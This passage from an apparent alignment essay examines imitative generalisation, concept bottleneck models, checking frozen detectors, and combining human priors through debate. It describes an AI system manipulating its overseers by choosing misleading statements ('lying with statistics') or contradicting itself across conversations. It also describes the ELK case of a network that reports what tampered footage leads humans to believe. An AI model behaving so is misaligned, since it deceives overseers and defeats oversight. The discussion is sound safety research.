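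That last claim conflates missing concepts with not knowing the model's rule. With hard concepts and no side channel, the concept values and weights completely determine the model's answer. If the list lacks the eye colour that separates huskies from malamutes, the answer will often be wrong, but the reader still knows what rule the model applies to its concept values. In a model with 500 unnamed units, the reader doesn't know the rule. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is therefore more convincing for a radiologist who wants accurate grades than for someone who has to judge in advance how the model will treat unfamiliar cases.

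Partial readability can also give people grounds to reject a model. On AXRP, Barnes said that even very crude interpretability would be useful, for example if it showed that a model was thinking about a subject it shouldn't be, or that it was structured like an agent when nobody wanted one. A large weight on "snowy ground" is a good reason to reject a husky classifier, even if a person understands little of the rest of the model.

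How much this helps depends on where the models come from. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, of which 60 respond to the dog, 30 rely on snow under its own name and 10 rely on snow under the name "fluffy coat". Rejecting the 30 obvious cases lowers the share that rely on snow from 40% to 14%. But if the developer then keeps only the best-fitting model, and the ten mislabelled ones have an advantage like the 500 nats above, the developer will keep one of those ten. Reading names and weights is therefore more useful for screening a few finished models than as part of a score that a computer maximises.

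### Conditions under which it would be enough

Partial readability could be enough if developers limited the influence of unnamed information and checked the detectors on the new data.

A developer could build a husky model so that its unnamed units together never change the score by more than 0.5 in either direction. If the named concepts give a photo a score of 2.1, the reader then knows that the model will answer "husky" whatever the unnamed units contain. If they give 0.3, the unnamed units may determine the answer. This limit applies to every possible photo, whereas Debot and Marra's score describes only the photos on which someone has tried switching off the side channel.

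The same limit does little to stop the unnamed units from outweighing people's judgment in a search. Raising the score by up to 0.5 can raise the log-probability of the correct answer by nearly 0.5 nats per photo, or nearly 5,000 nats over 10,000 photos. A thousandfold difference in plausibility adds only 6.9 nats. Guaranteeing that people's judgment could outweigh the units would require a limit of about 0.0007, which would make the units almost useless.

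Giving every candidate the same unread part would be more practical. A developer could train the detectors first, freeze them, and let the search vary only the rule that combines them. The second term of the prior would then be nearly the same for all candidates, so leaving it out wouldn't change their ranking much. The search could still find a rule that exploits a flaw in the frozen detectors, as the head did in the digit experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues. Passing only hard concepts to the rule would leave less to exploit.

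People would then have to check the frozen detectors on the new photos. If they compare a detector with their own judgment on 300 randomly chosen photos and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on such photos is below 1%. This takes 900 judgments for three concepts and 33,600 for the 112 bird attributes. Imitative generalisation already requires people to label a random sample of the new photos, so part of this work is unavoidable. A random sample can miss rare failures, so people should also look for photos on which the name and a likely shortcut would give different answers, such as huskies on lawns and short-haired dogs on snow.

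This only works for concepts that people can recognise in the new data. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, is about cases where they can't. In its main example, a camera films a diamond, and a robber tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after the theft. A network learns to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, from examples where people are confident of the answer. It could learn to report what has happened to the diamond, or to predict what a person watching the video would believe. Checking its answers against people's judgments of new videos wouldn't show which it had learned, because the tampering would fool the people.

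In their report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider comparing the network's answers across many situations. For example, people could look at two nearly identical break-ins, with obvious tampering in only one. A network that reports tampering only when people could notice it would then look suspicious. They suspect that a network could always appear consistent somehow, though they call their argument far from watertight. A concept detector trained on human labels raises the same question, because its name may describe the world or only what the labellers would have believed about it.

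### Judging many claims together

The husky rule has three concepts, but a hypothesis covering everything a network could learn from a large dataset would contain thousands of claims or more. People would find it hard to judge even if they could read every part.

One critic of Barnes's proposal objected that people are very bad at assigning prior probabilities even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason we need science. Barnes agreed that people aren't necessarily good at it, but argued that no better prior is available than the best judgment of people with AI systems helping them think. If they came to believe that a network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. Science collects evidence, she added, but it still needs a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit that evidence. Her reply makes a good case that the scheme needn't be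 worse than relying on a network's prior, but it doesn't show that people's priors are good enough for questions whose answers nobody can check.

The same critic saw no way, even in theory, to assign a prior to a large collection of claims, because the claims can interact in complicated ways. Barnes replied that people could compare two versions of z and say whether a change made it more or less plausible, without giving a number for the whole collection. This is enough for a search, which requires only which candidate is ahead and by how much.

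Comparisons make the task easier, but three problems remain. If two guidebooks differ only in whether huskies can have blue eyes, the plausibility of that change may depend on what the rest of the guidebook says about malamutes, so the person still needs to know the rest. The size of the difference in plausibility also matters, because the search has to weigh it against the fit. If all of 1,000 people prefer the coat rule to the snow rule, we can't tell from their choices whether they find it a thousand or a million times as plausible. And when two bottleneck models differ only in their encoders, people have nothing readable to compare.

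Irving explains why separate estimates are hard to combine. Suppose a person gives a probability of 0.9 to the sentence "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", and the same probability to three paraphrases of it and to "Tomatoes are usually red". The four husky sentences are almost certainly either all true or all false, so their joint probability is still about 0.9. The tomato sentence is independent of them, so including it lowers the joint probability to about 0.8. Multiplying all five estimates as if they were independent would give 0.59.

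The error can be much larger with more sentences. If 1,000 sentences each have a probability of 0.99, their joint probability is 0.99 when they all make the same claim and about 0.00004 when they are independent. How the sentences are related therefore changes the log prior by 10 nats. We also can't just sort them into groups of paraphrases. Irving points out that a network that generates sentences can move from the husky sentence to the tomato sentence in many small steps, so there is no clear boundary between claims. Concept lists written by language models have the same problem on a smaller scale when they contain near-synonyms.

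People usually cope by considering a few statements at a time. Irving hoped that the probability of the whole could be calculated from the probabilities of small groups of statements, but he had no precise version of this idea. A coin example shows that pairs aren't always enough. Someone tosses two fair coins and makes three statements: the first coin landed heads, the second coin landed heads, and the two coins match. Each statement has a probability of ½, and each pair has a probability of ¼. All three are true together with a probability of ¼, since two heads always match. If the third statement is instead that the coins differ, the probabilities of the single statements and the pairs stay the same, but all three can never be true together, which someone who looked only at pairs would miss.

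Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested that two AI systems could debate the total. One might claim that z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and the other 10⁻²⁴. They would split the text in half, find the half they disagree about, and repeat this until they reached a single sentence for a person to judge. Irving objected that this seems to assume the total can be worked out from judgments about one or two statements. Shah conceded that a person couldn't immediately judge the probability of the last sentence given all the others, but thought further debate could settle it. Irving didn't know what such a debate would look like, and took this as a sign that a workable one might not exist or would be hard to find.

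An AI system that argues for a particular answer could also choose which statements to present, which Irving calls "lying with statistics". For example, it could present claims as independent when they mean much the same thing, making their conjunction look less probable than it is.

A hypothesis can also seem plausible in every part that people check and still contradict itself. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, while a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A system could recommend stimulus to one person and a higher minimum wage to another, and neither would notice the conflict. Evan Hubinger, also an AI safety researcher, proposed letting an opposing system point out what the first system would have said in the other conversation. He acknowledged that this fails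 if the contradiction is spread over so many statements that no one can present it briefly.

### When the hypothesis resembles a network

Christiano's first description of the scheme allowed z to be as large as a library. Another network could produce z on request, and AI systems could quote the relevant passages to the people using it. This makes a large z easier to use, since identifying one dog requires only a few pages, but not much easier to judge, because its plausibility depends on all the pages.

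About a year later, Christiano had largely moved away from this picture. A trained network's weights are already a compact record of what it has learned from the data. He wrote that if z has to help people predict as well as that network does, it seems that z must look quite a lot like the weights. By then he was considering a person with plenty of time to study a z of that size, and leaving the problem of limited time for later. Irving also thought z would likely end up being the weights of a network that produces statements only on request. Barnes connected this problem with a central goal of interpretability research, which is to turn an enormous number of weights into something a person can learn from.

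If they are right, only a very small part of z is readable in a concept bottleneck model. The bird model's 22,400 head weights are already a lot to read, but an image encoder typically has tens of millions of weights. Most of what the model has learned about birds is in the encoder, and people have only the concept names to help them interpret it.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* treats this as a problem that imitative generalisation can't solve alone. The most helpful instructions a search could find might be opaque, such as "Run this physics simulation, it's great". People could follow them and make excellent predictions without learning whether anyone in the simulated future was alive. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore want a reliable translation from whatever model of the world works best into concepts that people care about. They believe finding this translation is much of the difficulty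 of their whole plan. Friedl and colleagues (2026) later formalised the problem with diagrams that show how an agent's decisions depend on the rest of its environment. A concept encoder is a small-scale attempt at such a translation, trained on examples people could label.
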